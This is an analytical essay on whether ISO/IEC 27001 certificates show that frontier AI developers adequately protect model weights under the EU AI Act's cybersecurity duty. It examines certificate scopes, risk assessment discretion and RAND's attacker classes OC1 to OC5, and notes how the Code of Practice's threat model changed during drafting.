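# Can ISO/IEC 27001 certification show that frontier model weights are adequately protected?

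## Model weights, the ISO/IEC 27001 certificate and the EU duty to protect

ISO/IEC 27001 is the international standard for managing information security. Organisations that meet it can get a certificate from an outside auditor, and several developers of frontier AI models, the most capable models of their day, have one. Since August 2025, EU law has required developers of such models to keep them secure. A certificate would be a convenient way to show a regulator that a developer has done so, especially for the model weights, the part a thief would most want. Whether it does show this depends on what the auditor certifies and what the law requires, and the standard and the law have different purposes.

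### Model weights and why a theft is final

A trained AI model consists largely of numbers. During training, the developer feeds data through the model while a program repeatedly adjusts these numbers to improve its outputs. The final values are the model weights, which EU texts call model parameters. For a study on protecting weights, RAND, a US non-profit research organisation, interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies (RAND, 2024). According to the study, a frontier model's weights take up terabytes of storage.

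Almost everything expensive about a model ends up in that file. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (the word fragments in which a language model reads and writes). These are 2024 figures, but the gap between them matters more than the exact amounts. Someone who has copied the weights doesn't need the computing power, training data and accumulated tricks required to rebuild the model from scratch. They need only enough computing power to run it and knowledge of its architecture (the structure of the network), which they may be able to infer from the weights.

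RAND's researchers also concentrated on weights because they are easier to protect in practice than architectures or training data. An engineer can memorize an architecture, and many people need to know it to do their jobs. Developers often collect training data from public sources, so others can collect much of it too. A weight file of several terabytes is harder to move unnoticed, and most of the people and programs that use it never need to read all of it. But customers expect the model to be online at all hours, so a commercial developer cannot simply keep the file offline.

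If a thief copies the weights, the developer cannot recover or disable the stolen copy. The thief can make further copies on machines the developer does not control and may never learn about. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites press reports about a Meta language model that had leaked online by March 2023 and a model whose leak Mistral's chief executive confirmed in January 2024.

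A developer whose weights are stolen loses its investment and perhaps its lead over competitors. People who never dealt with the developer may lose more, if the model could help somebody make a weapon or attack a power grid. While customers use a model through the developer's own interface, the developer can monitor what they do with it. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for AI developers, lists other examples of safety measures, including filtering a model's inputs and outputs and limiting access to vetted users. A thief who runs the weights on other machines avoids all of these. Training the model to refuse dangerous requests changes the weights themselves, so a stolen copy keeps that training, but whoever holds the copy can train it further and may undo it.

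This gives the public a stake in a decision that a company would normally make alone. A company that weighs only its own losses will tend to spend less on security than outsiders would want. RAND's researchers similarly argue that one security team's idiosyncratic view could have consequences far beyond its organisation, so outsiders need a shared understanding of how a company's measures translate into actual security. A recognised certificate is an obvious candidate for providing that understanding.

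### What the certificate certifies

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish ISO/IEC 27001, whose current edition dates from October 2022. An organisation meets the standard by building an information security management system (ISMS), made up of the policies, roles, risk assessments and reviews it uses to manage the security of its information. *ISO/IEC 27000:2026*, the American National Standards Institute's introduction to the wider family of documents, presents ISO/IEC 27001 as the one to which organisations can be certified, alongside guidance on controls (ISO/IEC 27002) and on managing risks (ISO/IEC 27005).

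The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, which cover the organisation's context, leadership, planning, support, operation, performance evaluation and improvement. The British edition, BSI's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022), states in its opening pages that these requirements are generic, meant for organisations of any type and size, and that an organisation claiming conformity may not leave any of them out. It also says the standard can be used to assess an organisation's ability to meet its "own information security requirements", a phrase that matters for what certification can show.

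*Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (ISO/IEC, 2022), the final draft that national standards bodies voted on before the standard was published, sets out the steps a frontier developer must take to get a certificate. First, the developer identifies which outside parties have an interest in its information security and what they require. These requirements can include legal ones, so the EU duty could be among them, but the developer decides which requirements it will address through the ISMS. It then sets the system's boundaries, considering its dependencies on other organisations (for an AI developer, typically the cloud company whose servers it rents), and records the result in a scope statement.

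Next, before assessing its risks, the developer sets the criteria it will use, including the level of risk it will accept. It then identifies how information inside the boundary could lose its confidentiality, integrity or availability. A theft of weights, for example, is a loss of confidentiality. The developer assigns each risk an owner, judges its consequences and "realistic likelihood", determines the level of risk and compares that level with the criteria.

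The assessment depends heavily on the developer's judgement. One developer might think an outsider is unlikely to copy the weights from the servers that answer customers' queries, and count the consequence as a lost commercial lead. Another might expect a foreign intelligence service to try, and count deaths among the consequences. The clause on risk assessment requires consistent, valid and comparable results, so an auditor could object to an assessment that ignored an obvious danger. But the clause does not list attackers or harms against which to test the developer's view.

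The developer then chooses how to treat each risk and determines the controls it needs. A control is any measure that reduces a risk, from a locked door to an encryption scheme. The developer may design its own controls or take them from any source. After choosing them, it compares them with Annex A, the standard's list of reference controls, to check that it has overlooked nothing necessary. Annex A has 93 controls, down from 114 in the previous edition, according to ANSI's *ISO/IEC 27001:2013 & ISO/IEC 27001:2022 Comparison*. The number fell because the drafters merged 56 of the old controls into 24, even though they also added 11 new ones.

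So Annex A works as a checklist. A note in the final draft describes its controls as "possible" and not exhaustive. The developer can exclude any of the 93 if it justifies the exclusion. Its Statement of Applicability lists the necessary controls, the reasons for including them, the reasons for excluding any Annex A controls, and whether each necessary control is in place. The Statement can therefore list a control as necessary before the developer has implemented it. Finally, the risk owners approve a treatment plan and accept the residual risk, which is the risk that remains once the controls are working.

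Once the developer has put all this into operation and done its own internal audits and management reviews, it hires a certification body. ISO does not issue certificates. It defines certification as written assurance from an independent body that a product, service or system meets specific requirements. The certification body may be accredited, meaning an accreditation body has formally recognised that it works to international standards, but accreditation is not compulsory. According to *ISO accreditation vs ISO certification* by DNV, a company that sells such audits, a developer receives the certificate after its management system passes an initial audit, and regular further audits keep it valid.

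### Managing risk and resisting attack

The auditor has found that a developer manages information security as clauses 4 to 10 require. StandICT.eu's *ISO/IEC 27001:2022 Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection*, an abstract of the standard on a European standards portal, similarly describes a conforming organisation as having "put in place a system to manage risks". This finding does not establish whether a capable attacker would succeed in copying the weights. To find that out, somebody competent has to try, or at least examine the defences with a particular attacker in mind.

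The certificate does have some connection to results. Under the final draft, the organisation must evaluate whether its actions against risks are effective, and top management must ensure that the system achieves its intended outcomes. An organisation that sees a danger clearly and follows the clauses honestly ought to end up with defences that fit the danger. A certificate would mean a great deal if the developer had built its ISMS around the theft of weights by a serious attacker and counted harm to the public among the consequences.

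A developer that assumes weak attackers and accepts a high level of risk could also conform. Both developers would hold a certificate to the same standard, and an outsider who knew nothing else about them could not tell them apart. The differences would be in their scope statements, risk assessments and Statements of Applicability. According to the standard's introduction, interested parties can have confidence that the organisation manages its risks adequately, but the organisation chooses the criteria for adequacy. EU lawmakers also used the word "adequate" in the duty they placed on AI developers, but they tied it to something other than the developer's own criteria.

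### The EU duty

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties for model developers on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". These duties, set out in the Act's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, have applied since 2 August 2025. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk that comes from the high-impact capabilities of such models and has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the category includes models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), such as GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

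Providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, and report serious incidents. Their remaining duty, in paragraph 1(d) of the EU AI Act's *Article 55*, is to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. Recital 115, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that this protection should, if appropriate, last for the entire model lifecycle (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 115*). Paragraph 1(d) does not mention weights, though they are covered as part of the model. It also does not specify which attackers the protection should stop or how to judge whether it is adequate.

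The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, sets out the duty in more detail. Under Article 55, providers may rely on such a code to demonstrate compliance until a European harmonised standard is published. Meeting that standard would give a provider a presumption of conformity, meaning that regulators would assume it met the duties the standard covers unless someone showed otherwise. Signing the code is optional, but the legal duty binds providers whether or not they sign. CSET reported in July 2025 that Meta had refused to sign, while OpenAI, Google, Mistral AI and Anthropic had voiced support.

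Under Commitment 6 of the Code's Safety and Security chapter, signatories agree to protect their models and physical infrastructure well enough that the systemic risks from unauthorised release, unauthorised access and model theft are acceptable. By this standard, protection is adequate when it has reduced the danger to the public from a theft to an acceptable level. The commitment applies until the provider publishes the weights for download or securely deletes them.

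CSET points out that the Code lets providers decide which systemic risks are acceptable. ISO/IEC 27001 also leaves the threshold to the organisation whose security is in question. But a signatory to the Code must describe and justify its criteria in a framework that it notifies to the AI Office, the Commission department that oversees these models, and it must not proceed with a model whose systemic risks it finds unacceptable. It must also weigh systemic risk specifically. An organisation seeking an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate may count harm to the public when it assesses consequences, but the standard's clause on risk assessment does not single that harm out.

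Measure 6.1 requires each signatory to define a Security Goal, a statement of the threat actors that its security is intended to protect against. The goal must include non-state external threats, insider threats and "other expected threat actors", and must take account of at least the current and expected capabilities of the provider's models. The measure does not name states, though a provider whose model would interest a foreign government could hardly leave them out of the actors it expects. It also does not sort attackers by strength, as RAND did with its five classes, which run from amateurs to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Because the provider must still name the actors it intends to protect against, outsiders can judge its defences against those actors.

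Under Measure 6.2, the signatory then implements mitigations that meet the goal, including those in Appendix 4 of the Code, which range from a register of every stored copy of the weights to background checks on staff. It may introduce them in stages as a model grows more capable. If it does not follow one of the specific measures in the appendix, it must substitute another that achieves the same objective and explain the substitution to the AI Office. Annex A is more permissive, because an organisation can exclude a control by justifying the exclusion and does not have to replace a control that its own risk assessment does not require.

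The commitment has one exemption, for models whose capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model whose weights anybody can download. The reason is presumably that a thief gains little from stealing a model when a better one is free. RAND likewise saw no value in guarding copies of a model already in public hands. Each strong public release can therefore take some older closed models out of the commitment. The exemption could also be hard to apply, because it is not obvious that "inferior" describes a model that is weaker than a public one in most respects but stronger in one dangerous field. Article 55(1)(d) contains no such exemption.

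The Code refers to international standards in two places. According to a recital, signatories may be able to rely on them "to the extent they cover the provisions of this Chapter". In its report to the AI Office on each model, a provider must also explain how its mitigations meet the Security Goal, including how far they align with relevant international standards or other guidance, such as RAND's study. An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate could therefore form part of a provider's case that it meets the goal. But the British edition of the standard carries a notice that compliance "cannot confer immunity from legal obligations".

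### The questions for a regulator

How much the certificate adds to that case depends on the scope, risk assessment, controls and audit behind it. The developer draws the boundary of its own ISMS, so a regulator has to know whether it includes the weights on every system that holds a copy, during training as well as after release. The regulator also needs to know which attackers the risk assessment considered, because an assessment limited to ordinary criminals gives little support to a Security Goal that includes insiders and well-resourced outsiders. The Statement of Applicability would show which controls the developer selected against those attackers, which it left out and why, and which were only planned when it wrote the document. Finally, the regulator needs to know whether the certification body checked that the controls work by reading policies and interviewing staff, by inspecting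 the machines that hold the weights, or by having someone try to steal the weights.

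## Whether the certificate's scope reaches the weights

The auditor's findings apply only within the scope that the organisation has set for its information security management system. If a developer keeps a copy of the weights on a system outside that scope, the certificate gives no evidence about how well the developer protects that copy, even though stealing it would be enough to obtain the weights.

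### How an organisation draws the boundary

Clause 4.3 of ISO/IEC 27001:2022 requires an organisation to determine the "boundaries and applicability" of its ISMS. In doing so, it must consider the external and internal issues that affect whether the ISMS can achieve its purpose, the requirements of interested parties such as regulators and customers, and the interfaces and dependencies between its own activities and those of other organisations. For a frontier developer, the external issues might include foreign governments' interest in its models.

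The clause does not require any particular system, site or kind of information to be in scope. The organisation must meet every requirement of the standard, but it may do so for only one part of its business. A developer could therefore run a conforming ISMS for its customer services and leave out its research department.

A developer that rents servers cannot bring the cloud company's buildings and staff under its own management system, but it can include its own side of the arrangement, such as the contract, the settings on the rented machines and the list of people who may log in to them. *How to set the scope of the ISMS*, a guide from the compliance software company ISMS.online, advises organisations to think about what they can control or influence. It also tells them to record what is out of scope and the main interfaces and dependencies between their activities and those of other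 organisations. A developer that followed this advice would have an internal document showing where weights cross the scope's boundary.

Outsiders usually see much less. Clause 4.3 requires the organisation to have its scope "available as documented information", but not to publish it. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, the scope is meant to summarise the objective of the ISMS concisely. Some public versions are very short. BSI, which publishes the British edition and also certifies organisations, has an entry in its certificate register for Microsoft's UK subsidiary, dated March 2013 to March 2028. The scope is a single line of business functions, including "Azure Cloud & AI", human resources and three unexplained abbreviations. It shows that some AI work is covered, but not which machines or files.

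A longer scope statement can also leave it unclear whether the weights are covered. EY CertifyPoint's *Certificate* (2024) for Google's common infrastructure, which expired in May 2024, is six pages long and lists data centres and offices around the world. At those locations it covers "selected production infrastructure", and only for enterprise customers. The certificate does not identify the selected infrastructure or specify whether machines that train models count as production. It refers to an internal Google manual for the restrictions on the ISMS. All 93 Annex A controls were in scope, but they apply only within the ISMS boundary.

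### What the developers publish

OpenAI gives more detail than the other specialist AI companies. An undated notice on its *Trust Portal* announces a certificate for the ISMS behind ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu and the API, the interface through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), last updated on 28 July 2026, lists at least six of the company's eight enterprise products as in scope for ISO/IEC 27001: the API, the coding assistant Codex, and versions of ChatGPT for enterprises, education, healthcare and schoolteachers. The consumer version of ChatGPT does not appear on the page, although it also runs on OpenAI's models.

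OpenAI's *Security & privacy* page describes the certified management systems as "supporting" the API and the two ChatGPT services. It also reports an AI management system under a different standard, ISO/IEC 42001, which covers OpenAI's "consumer and business AI products and models". So OpenAI's published scope for ISO/IEC 42001 includes models, while its scope for ISO/IEC 27001 consists of services. This difference doesn't prove much, because the two standards have different purposes and OpenAI may have described each system in the terms its customers would look for.

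Other developers say less in public. In an undated support article about commercial products such as Claude for Work and its API, Anthropic lists ISO 27001:2022 among its credentials and invites readers to request the documents through its trust portal. Mistral says on its help pages that it complies with ISO 27001 and offers reports on request. Neither page includes a scope statement. On its undated *Security* page, xAI reports compliance with SOC 2 Type 2, another framework for independent audits of a company's controls, and refers customers who have signed a confidentiality agreement to its trust centre for details of its certifications. xAI may therefore hold an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate that the page does not mention.

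Google and Microsoft develop models and also rent computing power to others, so their scopes are much longer. The list that Google (2026) published on 16 July includes the Gemini app and Generative AI on Vertex AI, a cloud service for using AI models. It also includes Compute Engine and Cloud Storage, the machines and storage that Google rents out. Google has other certificates, each with its own scope, such as the one EY CertifyPoint (2025) issued for its advertising business, which is valid until May 2027. Anyone who wants to know whether Gemini's weights are covered would have to check each certificate separately.

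Even a scope that mentions data may not clearly cover weights. Google's certificate for hosting French health records applies to the Google Cloud ISMS and covers listed products "along with the data contained or collected by those offerings" (Google, 2025). Weights loaded into one of those products are arguably data it contains. But the certificate limits its scope to enterprise customers, which suggests its drafters were thinking of customers' data.

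Microsoft's certificate for its Azure cloud comes closest to describing a place where models are trained. Schellman's *Certificate of Registration* (2024), which ran from May 2024 to June 2026, covered Azure and other online services, "including their development, operations, and infrastructure". The listed services included Azure Machine Learning, which customers use to build and train models; Azure Singularity, which was listed without explanation; and the Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft offers OpenAI's models. Any copies of OpenAI's weights running in that last service would therefore have been within the certificate's scope. A regulator assessing how well a developer's weights are protected may also need to read the certificate of a company that hosts them.

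None of these published scopes mentions a cluster that a developer uses to train its own frontier models, a research environment or a store of weights. Some of these may still be covered by the certified systems. A server needs the weights to answer a query, so an ISMS that covers the API should also cover the servers that hold the deployed copies. It may also cover the store from which staff load those servers, if the developer counts the store as part of the service. The published wording does not specify how much of the infrastructure behind the API is covered.

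### One model in five places

A hypothetical developer keeps copies of one model's weights in five places. The training cluster, a group of linked machines, still holds the copy it produced. A checkpoint store holds versions saved at intervals during training, so that a crash would not destroy weeks of work. Researchers have a copy in the environment where they run experiments. An outside evaluator has one on its own systems to test the model for dangerous capabilities. An inference fleet of servers rented from a cloud company holds the copy used to answer customers' queries.

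The developer could write its scope statement in several ways. A product scope might cover "the ISMS supporting the API and business chat services". A whole-company scope might cover all the developer's activities, staff and sites. A scope written around the weights might cover every system and process the developer uses to store, run, move or delete them. The table shows which copies of the weights each scope would cover.

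| Location of the copy | Product scope | Whole-company scope | Scope around the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training cluster | Probably outside | Inside | Inside |
| Checkpoint store | Inside only if the developer treats it as part of the service | Inside | Inside |
| Research environment | Probably outside | Inside | Inside |
| Evaluator's systems | Outside | Only the developer's handover and contract are inside | Only the developer's handover, contract and checks on the evaluator are inside |
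| Rented inference fleet | Developer's use of the servers is inside, cloud company's operations are outside | Same as product scope | Same as product scope |

With the product scope, a reader can be fairly confident about only one of the five places, and even there only about the developer's side. The other copies may be well protected, but the certificate would not show it. For example, the same login system and security team might serve the whole company, in which case research would benefit from controls the developer set up for its products.

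The whole-company scope covers the training cluster, the checkpoint store and the research environment, but the weights become one asset among thousands. Although the developer would have to include them in its risk assessment, it could spend most of its effort on customer records and payroll and still describe its scope accurately.

A scope written around the weights focuses the assessment on them, but the developer could draw it too narrowly. For example, it might include the machines that hold the weights but exclude the office systems where administrators read their email. An attacker who took over an administrator's laptop could then log in to the protected machines as that administrator. To cover these routes to the weights, the developer would have to add staff accounts, laptops and the systems on which it builds its software, and the scope might then include nearly the whole company.

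None of the three scopes makes the evaluator's systems part of the developer's ISMS, because another organisation runs them. The developer can require protections by contract, and the evaluator can get its own certificate with a scope that includes the relevant machines. The developer could instead keep the weights on its own systems and have the evaluator test them there.

The rented fleet also depends on two organisations, which could both hold valid certificates and still leave a gap between them. The cloud company's certificate might cover how it runs its storage service, but its customer, the developer, decides which accounts can read the weight file. If one of those accounts belongs to a research team outside the developer's scope, neither company's certified ISMS covers how that team uses its access. The standard makes organisations consider interfaces like this one, but the developer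 still has to notice it. OpenAI reports that the infrastructure serving its products runs on cloud providers, so this division of responsibility matters for real developers too.

The answers in the table would also change over time. A developer might open a new training cluster a month after an audit, or send a copy of the weights to a second evaluator. Published scopes also change. OpenAI's grew from the three services in its original notice to at least six products, and Google revised its list in May and July 2026. A regulator would need to compare the scope with the locations of the weights on the same date.

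### Why developers certify products

A developer has good reasons to choose a product scope. Business customers send it contracts, source code and medical records, and want to know whether it will keep that data safe. OpenAI says its trust portal exists to give customers confidence in "our ability to protect your data". Anthropic similarly refers to the security of its users' information in the article that lists its certificates. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* page also presents the company's data protection practices as support for customers in meeting their own legal duties.

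A shared certificate also saves work. A summary of a BSI customer story, *Microsoft strengthens cloud security and privacy with BSI certification*, credits certification with reducing the need for customers to make their own on-site audits. BSI sells certification, so this is not neutral evidence, but the claim is plausible because a cloud company could hardly let thousands of customers each inspect its data centres. For this purpose, it makes sense to certify what customers buy. The auditor's *Microsoft365 ISO Report*, for example, describes the audit as certifying the processes that govern services customers can purchase in various combinations.

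A narrower scope is also easier to manage. ISMS.online warns that in a large enterprise it can be politically and practically difficult to settle on a scope the organisation can control. A research department that changes its tools every few weeks would make this harder. The same guide also reports pressure from certification and accreditation circles, and from powerful customers, for a scope covering the whole organisation. But a customer who wants that is probably concerned about its own data, and may stop asking once it knows that the scope includes every system handling that data.

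The developer's systems for customer data and for weights overlap only partly. Inference servers hold both, so an intruder there could threaten either. But the weights exist before any customer sends a query, and the checkpoint store may never contain customer data. OpenAI, for example, does not train its models on business customers' data by default. A certificate scope covering only the systems that handle those customers' data could therefore exclude the training cluster, and the customers would have little reason to object.

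Customers can also push for a wider scope, because they can take their business elsewhere. But if somebody steals the weights and uses them to attack a hospital, the patients may never have dealt with the developer, and they had no contract that let them ask which of its systems the certificate covered.

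## Which attacker the risk assessment plans for

Even if the certification's scope includes every copy of the weights, the developer still has to decide who might try to steal them and how much of that risk to accept. ISO/IEC 27001 covers these decisions in clauses 6.1.2 (risk assessment) and 6.1.3 (risk treatment). The certificate doesn't report the outcome of either process.

### From risk criteria to accepted risk

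Clause 6.1.2 requires the developer to set its risk criteria before it assesses risks, which makes it harder for a manager to loosen the criteria after finding a risk that is expensive to treat. Many organisations score likelihood and consequence from 1 to 5 on a grid, multiply the two scores, and treat any risk above a chosen threshold. The standard doesn't prescribe the grid or the threshold.

The developer's list of risks might include the entry "an outsider copies the weights from the checkpoint store". The clause doesn't require the developer to specify which outsider, although the likelihood of success depends heavily on who is trying. A security team could write a single entry with ordinary criminals in mind, because it deals with them every week, and still satisfy the clause if it applies its method consistently.

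The developer has to assign each risk a "realistic" likelihood, so an auditor could challenge a developer that rated theft by a state as impossible. But the standard doesn't name an attacker or set a minimum strength of attacker that the defences must withstand. If the developer puts the yearly chance of such a theft at 1% and the auditor thinks it is 10%, the requirement to be realistic doesn't include a figure that would settle the disagreement.

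Clause 6.1.3 covers risk treatment. The usual options, set out in the guidance standard ISO/IEC 27005, are to change the risk by adding controls, avoid it by giving up the activity, share it with another party, or retain it. Avoidance and sharing suit model weights badly. Avoiding the risk could mean not training the model, and sharing it could mean buying insurance, which would pay the developer some money but leave the thief with the weights. The developer is mostly left with adding controls or retaining the risk.

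The risk owners then accept the residual risk. They are people with the authority to manage it, perhaps the head of infrastructure or the chief security officer. The people a thief might harm with the model have no part in that decision.

RAND's study of weight security describes this kind of flexibility as part of a wider trend, in which general security frameworks have moved away from predefined levels and towards letting each organisation define its own requirements. RAND's example is the Cybersecurity Framework of NIST, the US standards agency, but ISO/IEC 27001 works in much the same way. Organisations can fit security to their needs, but without some other way of calibrating their assumptions about attackers, they can reach "wildly different conceptions" of what robust security requires. RAND considers this reasonable when an organisation is mainly responsible for its own economic well-being,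 but a problem when its security affects society at large. It also warns that a fixed list of requirements can distract an organisation from its particular weaknesses.

### RAND's five classes of attacker

The study sorts attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, to give developers and governments a common vocabulary. Each class has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, for a system that can probably stop attacks of that class. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later study on protecting the techniques behind AI models, reproduces the OC definitions unchanged.

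| Class | People and time | Budget for the operation | What the attacker starts with | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure or access | SL1 |
| OC2, opportunistic professionals | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access | SL2 |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no access; an insider has fewer resources but significant access | SL3 |
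| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber institutions | 100 people from various professions, one year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, ability to intercept communications | SL4 |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | SL5 |

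The classes are points on a scale, and each includes the capacities of those below it. The names are only examples. An operation's class depends on its resources, so a very rich criminal group could in principle exceed OC3.

A commercial security team is perhaps most likely to misjudge OC4, because it sounds exotic. By RAND's definition, the top cyber-capable nations can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, so a frontier developer could face one without being a state's single most important target. OC5 covers only the handful of operations that the most capable states give top priority.

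The levels also offer weaker assurance towards the top. A system at SL3 "can likely thwart" OC3, and one at SL4 can likely stop most OC4 operations. A system at SL5 is defined only as one that somebody "could plausibly" claim would stop most OC5 operations. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community. A developer could therefore name the strongest states as its expected attackers and still have no way to stop them, except perhaps by not building the model.

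### How RAND estimated what each class can do

The researchers first compiled 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories that range from exploiting software flaws to bribing staff. They searched for evidence that anyone had used each one against a real system. Without public evidence, they could still include a vector if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts reported real cases that were not public.

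They then asked the 32 experts they interviewed how feasible each vector was for each class. The experts commented on draft scores over several rounds and later debated them at workshops. Most experts gave feedback on only a minority of the vectors, and some of the feedback was not numerical, so the researchers describe the final scores as a "center of mass" of opinion rather than a mathematical average.

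Each score from 1 to 5 stands for a range of probabilities that a single operation succeeds. The table shows the ranges for some of the scores RAND published.

| Attack vector | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiving staff (social engineering) | Over 80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Bribing staff or winning their cooperation | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Finding less secure copies of the data | 40–60% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
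| Drawing on a large stock of unknown software flaws | 20–40% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Eavesdropping and wiretaps | 20–40% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Getting an agent hired | Up to 20% | 40–60% | Over 80% |
| Reaching a network cut off from the internet | 20–40% | 20–40% | 60–80% |
| Armed break-in | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 60–80% |

A developer planning for OC3 already faces 13 attack vectors, out of 38, with a score of 4 or 5, meaning the attacker has at least a 60% chance of success. The number is zero for OC1, two for OC2, 18 for OC4 and 29 for OC5. The largest increases are from OC2 to OC3, which adds insiders and organised groups, and from OC4 to OC5.

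States also have methods that weaker attackers mostly lack. In its text, RAND counts eight attack vectors that are probably infeasible up to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, although its published scores show nine. They include placing an agent on the staff, putting pressure on the whole organisation, and evading a building's physical access controls. A risk assessment built around criminals might omit all of them. The same weights may also be stored in many places, and some copies may be less secure. RAND estimates that a criminal group has roughly an even chance of exploiting a less secure copy, while a state's standard operation is very likely to succeed.

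The chance that somebody steals a particular developer's weights may differ from these percentages. The experts assumed an average technology company with commonly available security, roughly SL1, and most frontier developers presumably have better security. An attack also counted as successful if it directly helped the attacker get closer to the weights, even if several more steps remained. On the other hand, a chance of "up to 20%" is high for something called "infeasible" when the loss is irreversible. The scores also describe a single operation, so the risk is higher if several attackers try.

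The experts agreed much more about the weaker attacker classes than about OC4 and OC5. Their opinions varied little on ordinary digital attacks but widely on supply chains, human intelligence and physical access. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against everyone, and others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. A developer that wants to rate the risk from states as low can therefore find an expert who would partly support it. RAND's scores are still a better starting point than one security team's guess, because their assumptions are explicit enough for others to dispute.

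### An illustration: whose losses count

Even if a developer and its auditor agreed on the attacker and the likelihood, they could disagree about which consequences to count. The figures below are invented for illustration.

Suppose a developer believes there is a 5% chance each year that a state will steal its weights. The theft would cost the developer $2 billion in lost business and everyone else $50 billion through attacks that the stolen model makes possible. A new control would cost $300 million a year and cut the chance of theft to 2.5%.

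| Losses counted | Expected yearly loss without the control | Expected yearly loss with it | Yearly saving | Saving after the cost of the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own ($2bn) | $100m | $50m | $50m | –$250m |
| Everybody's ($52bn) | $2.6bn | $1.3bn | $1.3bn | $1bn |

If the developer counts only its own losses, it would spend $300 million to save $50 million, so it has good commercial reason to accept the risk. If it also counts losses to others, the same control saves $1.3 billion a year and is worth buying.

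Better information about states would not necessarily change the decision. The control pays for itself if theft is at least 30% likely each year, counting only the developer's own losses, or about 1.2% likely, counting everybody's. Both 3% and 8% fall between these thresholds, so establishing which is the true figure would not change the decision in either case.

It seems that an assessment that accepts this risk could conform to the standard, since the developer has followed every step and clause 6.1.2 does not require it to count losses that fall on people outside the company. Real assessments rarely put a dollar figure on everything, but a scoring grid can produce the same result less obviously. If the scale for consequences runs from "minor loss of revenue" to "threat to the survival of the company", a public disaster that the company survives will not get the top score.

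Lawsuits, fines and public anger would shift some of the $50 billion back to the developer, so its own loss might exceed $2 billion, but in this example it would have to reach $12 billion before the control paid for itself. The developer could also decide to address its EU duty through the ISMS, which would bring the public's losses into the risk assessment as part of a legal requirement. Its risk criteria would then have to reflect that duty, and accepting the theft risk on commercial grounds would be much harder to justify. A regulator that wanted to give weight to a certificate would want written evidence that the developer had made this decision.

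### The reply that a provider can name states

A defender of the standard could answer that all this describes a bad assessment. The standard allows a developer to name foreign intelligence services as attackers, count public harm and set a very low threshold for acceptable risk. It also requires the organisation to consider its external circumstances, and control 5.7, added to Annex A in the 2022 edition, calls for collecting and analysing information about threats. A frontier developer that did this honestly would be unlikely to overlook states. According to RAND, the director of the FBI has implied that China's hacking workforce exceeds 175,000, and reported estimates put North Korea's spending on cyber operations at $400 million to $800 million.

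The reply is right that the standard allows a developer with a well-run ISMS to plan for OC4 or OC5, and the continuing cycle of assessment and review would then help keep the plan current. But the certificate is the same whether or not the developer did any of this, so the reply is weaker as an argument for relying on the certificate.

A frontier developer would struggle to justify excluding Control 5.7, on threat intelligence, but the control only requires it to collect and analyse information about threats. The developer can read an excellent report on state hackers, record the danger in its risk assessment, and still accept the risk because the defences would cost too much.

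Threat intelligence is biased because it draws largely on detected attacks, and RAND notes that the most persistent attackers typically go unnoticed for years. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A developer that estimates likelihood from known incidents will therefore tend to rate the risk of state theft too low, even when acting in good faith.

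Estimating an attack's likelihood from its price has a similar problem. A security team might reason that few attackers would spend $500,000 to buy or develop an unknown flaw in a web browser, even though a state that already has one, and the infrastructure to exploit it, can use them again for much less. According to RAND, some senior security experts are unfamiliar with some of these tools or presume they are infeasible. An auditor who also presumes they are infeasible would find nothing unrealistic in the assessment.

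### How the Code's threat model changed

The EU's Code of Practice instead has the provider specify in a Security Goal which attackers it intends to protect against. During drafting, the Code nearly set a minimum strength for those attackers as well.

*Take-Aways (AI)*, a summary on the Swiss data-law site datenrecht.ch, reports that the security commitment in the Code's third draft, from March 2025, required measures that met at least RAND's SL3, and that such concrete targets were new in that draft. A provider would have had to defend against OC3, which includes crime syndicates, disgruntled employees, well-resourced terrorists and industrial spies, but would not have had to stop a state. ISO/IEC 27001 sets no such minimum, whereas under the draft a provider that planned only for hobbyists would have fallen short regardless of its own risk criteria.

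The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) says in its drafting principles that measures should be specific enough for providers to know how to meet them, and that the Code can stay current by pointing to outside sources, such as consensus standards and risk registers. A target borrowed from RAND's research report fits both principles reasonably well. But RAND had said that its levels were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so making one of them a legal benchmark would have gone beyond their intended purpose.

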